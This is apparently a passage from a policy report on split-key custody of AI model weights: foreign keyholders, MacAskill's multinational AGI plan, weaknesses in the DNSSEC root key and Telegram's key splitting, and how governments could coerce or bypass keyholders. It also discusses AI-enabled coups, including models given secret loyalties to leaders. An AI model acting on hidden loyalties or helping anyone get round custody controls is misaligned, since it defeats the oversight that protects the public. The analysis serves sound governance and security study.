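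## Does putting keyholders in other countries defeat the home state?

Keyholders abroad can stop the home state from opening stored weights, but only if the developer can't open them without foreign help either. They don't protect weights that are already in plaintext on machines in the home country. Keyholders abroad also tend to delay a state rather than stop it. The delay may be only days if the developer has kept a way to open the weights without them, or months if the state has to go through another country's courts.

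### The counting argument

Suppose a developer splits the key into n shares, any t of which can reconstruct it, and h of the keyholders are within the home state's reach. If the state can eventually make all h people cooperate, it can assemble the key alone when h is at least t. If h is less than t, it also needs t − h shares from abroad.

The developer, too, can start its model without foreign consent only if at least t keyholders are at home. The state can therefore coerce any quorum that the developer can convene there.

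The table below shows how this works for a 5-of-7 scheme. The last column assumes that all the keyholders at home give in and that each one abroad independently has a 20 percent chance of giving in within a month.

| Keyholders at home | Keyholders abroad | Foreign shares needed, by the state or the developer | Chance that the state opens the weights within a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
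| 4 | 3 | 1 | 49% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 18% |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 6% |

Requiring approval from one foreign keyholder gives modest protection, because the state can try all three and needs only one of them. Better protection requires several foreign approvals for every unlocking.

The home state may be able to reach a keyholder who is based abroad. A foreign bank with a large branch in the home country may count towards h, and so may a professor in Geneva who keeps his share in an American cloud account. A foreign keyholder who approves every request from the company provides no protection either, because the state can force the company to send one. He needs a way to check whether the people asking are being coerced, and a video call may not show everyone in the room.

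### MacAskill's nine-country proposal

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, has proposed dividing control of a model among governments. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (26 January 2026) sets out his plan for an international body to build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. He models the body on Intelsat, which several governments created in the 1960s to run communications satellites.

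The plan has nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. The project's data centres would be spread across the founders' territory, with half of the computers in the United States. "If technically feasible", the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree before the weights could be decrypted. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, another edition of the text, suggests Shamir's scheme or something similar.

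MacAskill says the encryption is meant to guard against American defection, for example if the United States took full control of the data centres once they had produced AGI.

He writes about distributing parts of the weights, but it would be easier for the founders to split a short decryption key. If each founder holds one share, the result is a 6-of-9 scheme, and the United States needs shares from five of the other eight countries. Its four Five Eyes partners would bring the total to five, so it would also have to persuade one of the four chip-supplying countries. Any four founders could block decryption by refusing.

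Six of the other countries could also decrypt the weights without the United States, if they held a copy of the encrypted file. This conflicts with the voting rules in the plan's treaty, which would give the United States a veto. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, and deploying a model or releasing its weights would need a two-thirds majority of votes as well as the consent of two thirds of the founders.

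The founders could remove the conflict by encrypting the weight key in two layers, one that only the United States can open and one that any five of the other eight countries can open together. The United States would still need five partners to recover the key, but it could lock everyone else out by refusing to open its own layer.

### Half of the computers on American soil

The plan's greater weakness is that the American data centres would need the weights in plaintext to train or run the model on ordinary servers. MacAskill fears a takeover just after the project creates AGI, when the new weights would still be in the memory of the machines that trained them. Officials who copied them then wouldn't need another country's key share.

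The project would also hire one or more companies to develop the model. MacAskill's examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are all American or American-owned, so many of the engineers with access to the weights would probably be within reach of the United States too.

As a second safeguard, his plan would let the leaders of every founding country use kill switches installed in the data centres. These address the takeover more directly than the encryption does. Switching off the American machines would clear their memory, and restarting the model would then take six shares, unless someone had kept a plaintext copy. The United States could defeat the switches by disconnecting them or by copying the weights first, because it would physically control the buildings.

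MacAskill doubts the Americans would accept the switches. In a footnote he offers a milder alternative, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden. Each founder would own a fraction of the project's chips and could destroy its own if it thought others were breaking the agreement. This would reduce the computing power available to a defector, especially if some of the foreign-owned chips were in the United States. But the weights would remain on American-owned chips, which could keep running the model.

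The founders could instead keep the complete weights out of the United States and use the American computers for other work, or to run only some of the model's layers. But MacAskill's proposal puts half of the computers there because this makes the project attractive to the Americans, electricity is generally cheaper there, and data centres are easier to expand. It would be much harder to persuade the Americans to accept the project if those machines couldn't run the best model.

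He presents the plan as a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. He has also become less sure that an international project is desirable. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development relatively little, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI systems do what people intend.

### The internet's root signing key

The DNSSEC root key, the internet signing key mentioned earlier, has keyholders in many countries. ICANN spreads them out to reduce risk, as its *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains. But it keeps the HSMs that contain the key in two American buildings, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia.

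The *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) from IANA, the part of ICANN that runs the system, requires three of the seven officers at each building to take part in activating a module there. Another seven people hold shares of a key that protects the backups, and the five-of-seven rule mentioned earlier applies only to them.

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists these 21 people under 17 countries. It lists one of Culpeper's officers, none of El Segundo's, and two of the seven backup keyholders as American. By the counting argument, the United States would need at least two more officers in either building, or three more backup keyholders.

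In practice the home state may not need any of the keyholders abroad. According to RIPE NCC (2020), the organisation that allocates internet addresses in Europe, each officer's smart card stays in a safe deposit box inside the building, and the officer takes home only the mechanical key to the box. IANA's policy requires each building to store everything needed to activate its modules. It also gives every card the same published PIN, 11223344. Agents with a locksmith could take three cards and activate a module while all the officers were at home in other countries.

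Such a break-in might take about two days, judging by IANA's experience in 2020, when it had to have one of its own safes drilled open. Davies (2020) recounts in *Root KSK Management in 2020* that staff in El Segundo were upgrading the locks on 11 February, the day before a ceremony, when a safe wouldn't open. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days, and the work took longer because the drilling triggered the lock's anti-tampering defences. Staff worried that the foreign officers would have to fly home before the safe was open. The ceremony took place four days late.

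Two months later the pandemic kept the officers from travelling. One of them, João Luis Silva Damas, considered the most likely option also the least desirable. ICANN's Californian staff, perhaps with a locksmith, would force open the deposit boxes while the officers watched remotely. IANA had already drilled out the boxes of two officers who had resigned. In the end, four officers sent their credentials to staff in Los Angeles, who stood in for them at the ceremony and produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three.

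Davies also says that IANA designed the buildings so that staff could operate the key in a disaster without the minimum number of officers. He calls the global dispersal of roles "your worst enemy" when recovering from an emergency like the pandemic. An operator that must always be able to use its key has a strong reason to build a way around its foreign keyholders, and a state that controls the building can use that workaround too.

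This is a reasonable choice for a replaceable signing key, and Davies explains that IANA designed the system mainly to detect secret access. An AI developer would have to give up any means of bypassing its foreign keyholders and let them take their cards home. IANA's backup keyholders keep their cards, according to its *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, but nobody needs those cards while a module works.

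### Telegram's divided keys

The messaging service Telegram, based in the United Arab Emirates, says it has split its keys to resist governments. Its *End-to-End Encryption FAQ*, an undated manual for support volunteers, covers ordinary chats, which Telegram stores on its servers. According to the manual, different legal entities in different countries control the data centres, and Telegram splits the decryption keys into parts and never keeps them with the data they protect. The manual concludes that a government would need court orders from several countries to obtain any data, and says Telegram has disclosed "0 bytes" to anyone.

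On 24 August 2024, French police arrested Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, at a Paris airport. They held him for four days before he was charged with crimes mostly involving illegal content on the service. Less than a month after the arrest, Fortune (2024) reported that Telegram had changed its terms of service. According to 404 Media's *Telegram Confirms it Gave U.S. User Data to the Cops*, Telegram had previously considered handing over data only in terrorism cases, but now considered it for crimes more generally.

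French authorities then received far more data. Telegram met four of their requests in the first quarter of 2024, six in the second, 210 in the third and 673 in the fourth, according to Malay Mail (2025). Telegram also gave more data to other countries. 404 Media's *Telegram Hands U.S. Authorities Data on Thousands of Users* reports that American authorities received data on 108 users in the first nine months of 2024 and 2,253 over the whole year. Shelton's *Telegram's growing mountain of data requests* reports that Telegram gave data on 22,777 users worldwide in the first quarter of 2025, up from 5,826 a year earlier.

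The arrest doesn't explain all of Telegram's cooperation. Gizmodo's *After Founder's Arrest, Telegram Began Sharing Info on Thousands More Users* found that the company was already answering thousands of Indian requests each quarter. Android Police relays a report in *Der Spiegel* that Telegram had also given data to German police in terrorism and child abuse cases, despite publicly denying any such disclosures.

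These figures count requests for internet addresses and phone numbers, so they don't show that anyone defeated the divided keys either. In June 2025 Telegram still maintained that it had never handed over private messages, according to Meduza's *Chats and punishment* (2025). Outsiders can't check that claim, or whether the keys are divided as Telegram describes. The service can search users' stored chats, so its running system must be able to read them, much as a server running a model can read the weights.

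The case does show how one person can undo a division of keys between countries. Durov didn't need foreign courts' consent to change the company's policy. If every entity that holds part of a key takes orders from the same founder, a state that detains him may get them all to cooperate. An AI developer should therefore count such entities as a single keyholder.

Russia had much less success from a distance. Its security service demanded Telegram's encryption keys, and Durov publicly refused (The Moscow Times, 2017). CryptoSlate's *Russian Supreme Court Orders Telegram to Hand In Its Encryption Keys* reports that the company then lost its appeal. But Durov lived abroad, and Telegram says it has no employees or servers in Russia, so the court had nobody it could jail. France could detain him because he flew to Paris. It lifted his travel restrictions only in November 2025, and investigators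 questioned him for a fourth time in July 2026, according to Point.md's *Pavel Durov a fost din nou audiat la Paris în dosarul din 2024*.

### Relatives, assets and travel

The home state may be able to pressure a keyholder who never visits by targeting family who live there. In early 2018 the Chinese authorities detained about two dozen relatives of Gulchehra Hoja, a journalist in Washington who covered the Uyghur region for Radio Free Asia. Her case shows that a state can apply this pressure quickly, and that it can fail, since she kept reporting. A developer can reduce the risk by choosing foreigners without close family in the home country, but this rules out many of its former employees.

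The home state can also impose sanctions on keyholders who have no family or home there. In 2025 the United States sanctioned judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court, which sits in The Hague. One of them, the French judge Nicolas Guillou, said that companies including Amazon and PayPal had closed his accounts. The court hadn't withdrawn the arrest warrants at issue by the end of the year, but its judges had chosen a job in which they expected political pressure. An engineer who agreed to look after a smart card may be less willing to lose access to banking services.

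The home state's allies can also arrest a keyholder who travels. In December 2018, Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of the United States as she changed planes in Vancouver. She fought extradition for almost three years, and Canada never extradited her. Nine days after her arrest, China detained two Canadians, and it released them the day she went home. A home state could likewise detain a host country's citizens to make that country's government produce a keyholder's share.

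### Orders that cross borders

A home state that wants to act lawfully can ask the host country for help under a mutual legal assistance treaty, in which countries agree to gather evidence for each other's criminal cases. The host's officials review the request and may need an order from their own courts. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama reported that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. The home state also needs a criminal case to cite. Its prosecutors could try to base one on the keyholder's refusal, for example by accusing him of helping the company defy an order.

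Governments can act faster if they have agreed to let each other send orders directly to companies. Since August 2026, authorities in most European Union countries have been able to order a communications or hosting company in another member state to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. These rules concern customers' data, so they might apply to a share that a keyholder had stored online, but not to one on a card in his desk.

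The United States often doesn't need to ask the other country for help. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, communications and cloud companies subject to American jurisdiction must produce customers' data in their possession or control, wherever they store it. Congress passed the act while Microsoft was challenging a warrant for emails stored in Ireland. An encrypted backup of the weights in an American company's Dublin data centre is therefore no safer from an American order than one in Virginia.

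American courts can also put pressure on foreign institutions that do business in the United States. In the 1980s a Florida court demanded records from the Cayman Islands branch of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank with an office in Miami. Cayman law restricted disclosure. The court fined the bank $25,000 a day, for a total of $1.825 million, and an appeals court upheld the penalty. A foreign bank or law firm that holds a key share could face a similar choice between breaking its own country's law and losing money in the United States.

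A friendly intelligence service doesn't need any of these procedures if it is willing to help the home state informally. An official from the host government may visit the keyholder and ask for the share on national security grounds. If the official can also forbid the keyholder to tell anyone, as a British disclosure notice can, the other keyholders might not know that the home state is one share closer to the number it needs.

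### Export rules for encrypted weights and keys

A developer's government may be able to stop the arrangement before it starts, because the developer has to send key shares abroad, and perhaps a copy of the encrypted weights. US export regulations treat encrypted files and keys differently. Sending unclassified technology or software abroad generally doesn't count as an export if it has strong end-to-end encryption and the sender doesn't deliberately store it in Russia or a country under an American arms embargo. The exemption also requires that no third party gets the means to decrypt it, which could be a hard condition to meet in a scheme that relies on outside keyholders.

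The regulations class passwords and decryption keys as "access information". If the technology needs an export licence, anyone who passes on access information knowing that this will release the technology without one needs comparable permission.

The rule applies more clearly to a whole key than to a share. Shamir proved that fewer than t shares reveal nothing about the key, so the developer can argue that sending that few abroad doesn't give anyone access. The argument fails if foreigners receive t shares and can get the encrypted file. A scheme that lets foreigners block an unlocking but not perform one is therefore easier to defend under the export rules. Courts haven't tested this reasoning, and a cautious company might apply for a licence anyway.

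In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence for the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. The department can still restrict particular models within days of their release, as its June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows.

An export order can't bring back key shares that are already abroad, so the developer is safer if it doesn't have to send new ones for each model. Threshold decryption avoids the need to send more, because foreign keyholders can use their shares of one long-lasting key for every new model. Officials could still forbid the developer to involve the foreign keyholders. That wouldn't give officials the weights, but the developer would have to either leave the model locked or create a new key with a quorum at home.

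### When the host wants the model

Moving shares abroad also gives other governments a chance to take them. A host country can detain the keyholders there or pass a law requiring them to cooperate, and it may want an advanced model as much as the home state does.

A host country that obtains a quorum of key shares still needs the encrypted weights. If the developer keeps every copy at home, the foreign shares are useless by themselves, but the home state can deny everyone the model by taking the disks. If the developer keeps a backup abroad, the country holding it needs only the key. Officials there could also decrypt the backup without damaging the home copy, so the developer might not notice.

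The counting argument applies to every country. The developer must give each country at most t − 1 shares to stop any one government from opening the weights, and at most n − t to stop any one government from keeping them locked. In a 5-of-7 scheme these limits are four and two, so a developer that wants both protections can put no more than two shares in any country, including its own, and needs at least four countries. MacAskill's 6-of-9 arrangement easily meets both limits.

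Governments can also cooperate. In the 5-of-7 scheme with two keyholders in each of three countries and one in a fourth, any three of the countries can together unlock the weights. A host might hand over its shares in return for a copy of the model. Both the home state and a second government would then have the model. For a developer worried about the spread of dangerous models, this is worse than an ordinary domestic seizure.

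Host countries that have poor relations with the home state are less likely to make such a deal. But they may be more likely to coerce their own keyholders, and the home state may regard placing shares there as a security threat. These risks are lower with close allies, but close allies are more likely to help the home state when it asks.

### Days or months?

These rough estimates extrapolate from cases about other secrets. They assume that the home state is determined and starts without warning.

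| Route | What the home state gets | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Copy plaintext weights from machines at home | The weights | Hours or days |
| Use spare cards or an emergency procedure at home | The key | Days |
| Issue an export order | No access, but it can stop new shares going abroad | Days |
| Ask a willing ally to approach a keyholder | Perhaps a share | Days or weeks |
| Detain someone who can give orders to the foreign keyholders | Perhaps all their shares | Weeks |
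| Sanction a keyholder or detain his relatives | A share, if he gives in | Days to start, then weeks or months |
| Fine a foreign institution that has business at home | A share, if it gives in | Months |
| Request help under a treaty | A share, if the host agrees | Months |
| Extradite a keyholder | Custody of him, but not necessarily his share | A year or more |

A state can pursue several routes at once, so the delay depends on how many foreign shares it needs. If it needs one, it waits only for the first foreign keyholder to give in, and a cooperative ally could help it get that share within a week. If it needs three from countries that don't usually cooperate with it, at least one will probably take months. But the developer also needs those three keyholders every time it unlocks the weights, which in practice limits the arrangement to archived models.

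## Should a developer build custody that its own government cannot break?

Keyholders abroad might keep an archived model from the home state for months. Whether a developer should want this depends on whom it would be keeping out. There is a strong case for stopping a few officials from secretly taking a powerful model for themselves. It is much harder to justify custody that would also defeat a law passed by the legislature and upheld by the courts. A threshold scheme works the same way in both situations, so the developer has to rely on its choice of keyholders.

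### The argument from concentration of power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Until now, even dictators have needed soldiers, civil servants and workers, who could refuse to obey. In December 2024, for example, several South Korean commanders refused orders after the president declared martial law. Their refusal probably prevented a greater catastrophe, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. AI systems that replaced such people might obey every order.

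Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. They worry that leaders could make such systems loyal to themselves, openly or in secret, or keep the best systems for their own use. Custody is mainly relevant to exclusive use. A head of state might demand the best model on national security grounds while everyone else had a weaker one. He could then use it to find gaps in the constitution, plan campaigns against opponents or hack the military's autonomous weapons. He might not need the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

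Davidson and his co-authors also think many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. If so, custody that a determined government could eventually break might still prevent some attempts.

### What a split key would add

Their recommendations only partly overlap with split-key custody. They suggest requiring several people's permission to use models that lack safeguards, and making security measures hold even against a company's senior executives. A threshold scheme can provide this protection for stored weights, so neither a chief executive nor a president could get a copy by persuading one engineer.

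But their main remedy for exclusive access is to give more people access. They would make most capabilities public and share the dangerous ones, under monitoring by several parties, with auditors, government safety institutes, and representatives of both the executive and the legislature. None of these people can use a locked model. Suppose a president has sole use of one company's model, and a second company has a model that is just as good. Letting Congress, auditors and the press use the second model would shrink the president's advantage, while locking it away would leave Congress without a comparable model.

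The keyholders would also have no say if an official with authorised access asked a running model to help plan a coup.

The same argument gives the public a reason to distrust the developer. Forethought's report on coups identifies leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to give a model secret loyalties. If custody kept everyone else away from the weights, it could protect a chief executive who had done this. Auditors need access to a model's internal workings and training data to look for such loyalties, so the keyholders would have to grant that access. The keyholders could also store a digital fingerprint of the weights, taken just after training, to detect later tampering.

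### The argument from democratic accountability

The Pentagon's case against Anthropic was partly about who makes the rules. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations, and people comply. He objected to letting "any one company dictate a new set of policies" beyond what Congress had passed.

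The government also argued that it couldn't rely on such a supplier. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports the government's claim that Anthropic might "pull the plug" at any time because of the company's ideological views. Justice Department lawyer Sharon Swingle told the appeals court that Anthropic was effectively demanding "an operational veto" over lawful uses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic's lawyer denied this, but a developer whose keyholders could refuse to unlock the next model would find that harder to deny.

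Some critics of the Pentagon also defend public control. In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, Gantt (2026) agrees with both of Anthropic's restrictions and calls the supply-chain designation an abuse of power. But he argues that a private company shouldn't decide what the military may do, because the public didn't elect the company's leaders and can't remove them. A new chief executive or board could also quietly drop the restrictions.

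Gantt also objects that private limits make Congress less likely to act. In the 1970s a Senate investigation, the Church Committee, exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI, and the public reaction led to a surveillance law in 1978. If the Pentagon had quietly accepted Anthropic's terms, he argues, voters would have learned less about the administration's approach to military AI, and Congress would have faced less pressure to legislate.

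Alan Raul also wants legislation. He thinks the dispute shows the need for a national policy on such AI, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* (2026). An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, calls it worrying that a company's resolve, rather than the law, kept the Pentagon from using Claude in autonomous weapons.

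Split-key custody would answer one of Gantt's objections but make another more serious. If outsiders held enough shares, a new chief executive couldn't abandon the company's limits alone. Congress can override a contract by passing a law that courts can enforce against the company. But if the necessary keyholders are beyond the courts' reach, even a law passed after full public debate might have no effect.

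A company can have a right to refuse business without having custody that its government cannot break. In *Pentagon to Anthropic*, Brown defends Anthropic's refusal. She thinks the Pentagon could reasonably have ended the contract in response, but she objects to its threats to compel or blacklist the company. Ordinary courts can protect a company from such threats, as the California court partly did, even if the company has no power to defy those courts.

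Supporters of resistance can reply that government control sometimes means control by very few people. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project. Harry Truman, the vice president, learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

Officials may also confuse loyalty to the law with loyalty to a leader. Posner (2026), in *Microsoft's Anthropic Brief Is About More Than AI*, argues that the Trump administration punishes businesses that don't show strict loyalty to the president. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* reports that nearly two dozen former senior military officers and officials supported Anthropic in court, arguing that government actions without a legal foundation weaken the military. These are good reasons to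 stop a president from taking a model on his own authority, but they don't justify letting a company overrule the legislature and the courts as well.

### Could resistance provoke an earlier seizure?

A state that expects to be locked out may act before that happens. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that if a leading AI company refuses certain uses, officials will look for ways to compel it instead of waiting for the market to solve the problem. They would probably start with reporting requirements and conditions on releases, and consider a takeover only if those failed or a crisis occurred. Once the military depended on a model, the state would demand assured access and the power to override the company.

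A simple calculation shows when split-key custody would make it attractive for officials to seize a model before a crisis. Suppose they value having the model in a crisis at 100 and put the political damage from a seizure at 50. Suppose also that, without a split key, a seizure has a 90 percent chance of working no matter when they try it. They then gain nothing by acting early, because they can wait to see whether a crisis comes and whether the company refuses to help.

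Now suppose the company will finish installing unbreakable custody next month, so officials must act before then or lose the option. Acting now is worth 90 times the probability of a crisis in which the company refuses, minus 50. Officials therefore gain by acting if they put that probability above about 56 percent. At 20 percent, they would still do better to leave the company alone.

The developer can lower that probability by agreeing in advance what it will supply in an emergency. Mondaq notes that OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement on the day of Anthropic's designation and said it contained the same two principles. OpenAI had put its protections into the technical system and arranged for its staff to work alongside the government's. This suggests officials may object less to the limits than to a supplier's independent control over them. If so, they would object strongly to a split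 key they had no part in designing.

Bostrom, by contrast, argues that a company could deter confiscation by keeping some of its data centres and model weights abroad, since a government that knew it couldn't capture everything might not try. But this deters a government only once the assets are abroad, and while the company is moving them, the government has a reason to seize them quickly.

Instead of seizing a developer's weights, a government could also train its own model or give its business to a more compliant company. A few officials might then have sole control of an advanced model, which is what Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. They advise against centralising AI development in a single project unless other risks make it necessary, partly because outsiders would find it hard to check such a project's work.

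### Why a threshold can't recognise a lawful order

A security module can verify a court's digital signature, but it can't determine whether someone threatened the judge, whether the court had authority over the case or whether a higher court will reverse the decision. A threshold scheme only counts shares, so the keyholders have to judge whether an order is lawful before they use theirs.

Keyholders may have to decide while the courts disagree. The two cases over Anthropic's designation produced opposite rulings within a month. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that one statute covers only sabotage or subversion by an adversary, while the other covers manipulation by "any person". Both rulings could therefore be correct. Neither case involved keys, but one was still unresolved more than eight months after the designation, and a keyholder might wait as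 long for certainty.

In other emergencies, keyholders might have only hours. South Korea's parliament voted to end martial law about two and a half hours after the president declared it. Commanders who refused orders before the vote had to rely on their own judgement.

Giving keyholders the final word on legality could also help them seize power. Forethought's report considers training AI systems to obey a committee that interprets their rules, much as courts interpret laws, and warns that the committee could then stage a coup. If a real supreme court claimed the powers of the president and Congress, the army would probably ignore it. Keyholders who control the only copy of a powerful model may not face a similar check.

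### Courts, delays and several branches

A developer could give a share to a court or legislature, so that an institution that checks the executive takes part in every unlocking. In the United States, Congress would probably have to pass a law before a federal court could hold a share, because federal judges decide disputes and don't normally look after companies' keys. The same judges might later have to rule on an unlocking they had helped to approve. The share also needs physical protection from the executive. The marshals who guard federal courts belong to the Justice Department, so the president may be able to obtain a share kept on a smart card in a courthouse safe.

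The government's own split-key scheme shows how key holders can be poorly chosen. In 1993 the Clinton administration introduced the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let investigators listen in. Each chip's key had two parts, so that no single agency could decrypt calls. But the administration gave one part to the Treasury Department and the other to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, both executive branch agencies that answered to the same president.

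A compulsory delay with public notice leaves the legal question to the courts. The two-week wait described earlier would be too short if judges took as long as the California court did to protect Anthropic, so a module might publish each request and wait 30 days. The delay works no matter who holds the keys, and the notice lets voters and legislators see what the government wants, which answers part of Gantt's objection.

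A government facing an attack would find a 30-day wait hard to accept, so the module could release the key immediately if all the keyholders agreed. Secret orders are a greater problem because the public notice would reveal them. The module could instead notify only a judge and the leaders of both parties, but a ban on disclosure might stop those people from warning anyone else.

The most ambitious design requires several branches of government to cooperate, so that an executive acting alone can't reach the threshold.

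### Five shares in three situations

Suppose a developer locks an archived model under a 3-of-5 scheme with these keyholders:

- the developer
- the Defense Department
- a custodian chosen by federal judges
- a custodian chosen jointly by both parties' leaders in Congress
- a university abroad

Assume that the government can coerce the developer but not the university.

| Situation | Shares available to the government | Result |
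|---|---|---|
| A court upholds a lawful demand for the weights | Defense Department, judges' custodian, developer | The weights open |
| The president defies a court ruling | Defense Department, developer | The weights stay locked unless one more keyholder gives in |
| The president controls the courts and Congress | Defense Department, both custodians, developer | The weights open |

Suppose Congress has passed a law that lets the Defense Department obtain the model in an emergency, and a court issues a valid order for the developer to comply. The judges' custodian follows the order. If the developer still refuses, the congressional custodian can supply the third share, so neither the developer nor the university can block the order.

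A president might defy a court order against the seizure and send agents to the developer. He would then have two shares, the developer's and the Defense Department's, and need one more. If the other three keyholders each have an independent 20 percent chance of giving in, he has about a 49 percent chance of getting it.

A 4-of-5 threshold would cut the president's chance to about 10 percent, because he would need two of the other three shares. But the developer and the university could then block a lawful order by refusing together. A better change is to keep the 3-of-5 threshold and give the Defense Department's share to a second foreign university. The president would then start with only the developer's share and need two of the other four, which gives him about an 18 percent chance. A lawful order could still succeed without an executive share, because the developer and the two custodians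 could provide the three shares needed.

If a president captures the other branches by installing loyal judges and congressional leaders, and they replace both custodians, he has the same shares that a lawful government would have with the agreement of all three branches. The module would respond the same way in either case.

Raising the threshold to four doesn't help, because someone who has captured the government can also coerce the developer. Under a 5-of-5 scheme, the foreign university could refuse and keep the weights locked, but it could also refuse an honest government with a valid court order. This problem has no mathematical solution, because if the branches of government can open the weights together when they act lawfully, whoever captures those branches can open them too. A scheme can withstand capture only if someone outside the government can overrule all of its branches.

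A developer that accepts the democratic argument should therefore let the branches of government open the weights together and rely on delay and public notice to make capture harder. It would also give up some freedom, since it would need two other keyholders to unlock the model.

### Who appoints and replaces the keyholders?

If the president could appoint both custodians, he would have a quorum without capturing the courts or Congress. Rules against dismissing the custodians may not be enough. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies, without giving Congress the notice the law requires. Eight sued, and a judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but didn't reinstate them.

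A dismissed custodian is better protected than an inspector general because his key share still works until three keyholders agree to issue new shares. But if he has left the card holding his share in a government office, his successor can take it.

The rules also have to prevent vacancies. If Congress's leaders can't agree on a custodian and the judges' custodian dies, any one of the three remaining keyholders can block an unlocking by refusing to take part. Each institution could name a deputy in advance, and fixed terms that end in different years would stop one president or Congress from replacing everyone at once. The developer shouldn't choose all the outside keyholders, because it could pick people who always take its side.

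Forethought's policy article recommends designing a government-led AI project in advance, with power divided among several parties, outside audits and clauses that end its authority after a set time. In a crisis, officials tend to use whatever plan already exists. The same reasoning applies to keyholders, since a developer that waits for a confrontation will have to choose them under government pressure.

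It is unclear whether any AI developer has published an arrangement for dividing a weight key among the branches of one government. Bostrom's proposal would instead give several countries keys that could together halt an AI company's data centres, and MacAskill's would divide control of the weights among governments. Before locking a model, a developer trying this could publish which offices would hold shares, how many shares would be needed to reconstruct the key, and how officeholders would be appointed and replaced. Legislators and courts could then object while the company could still change the plan.
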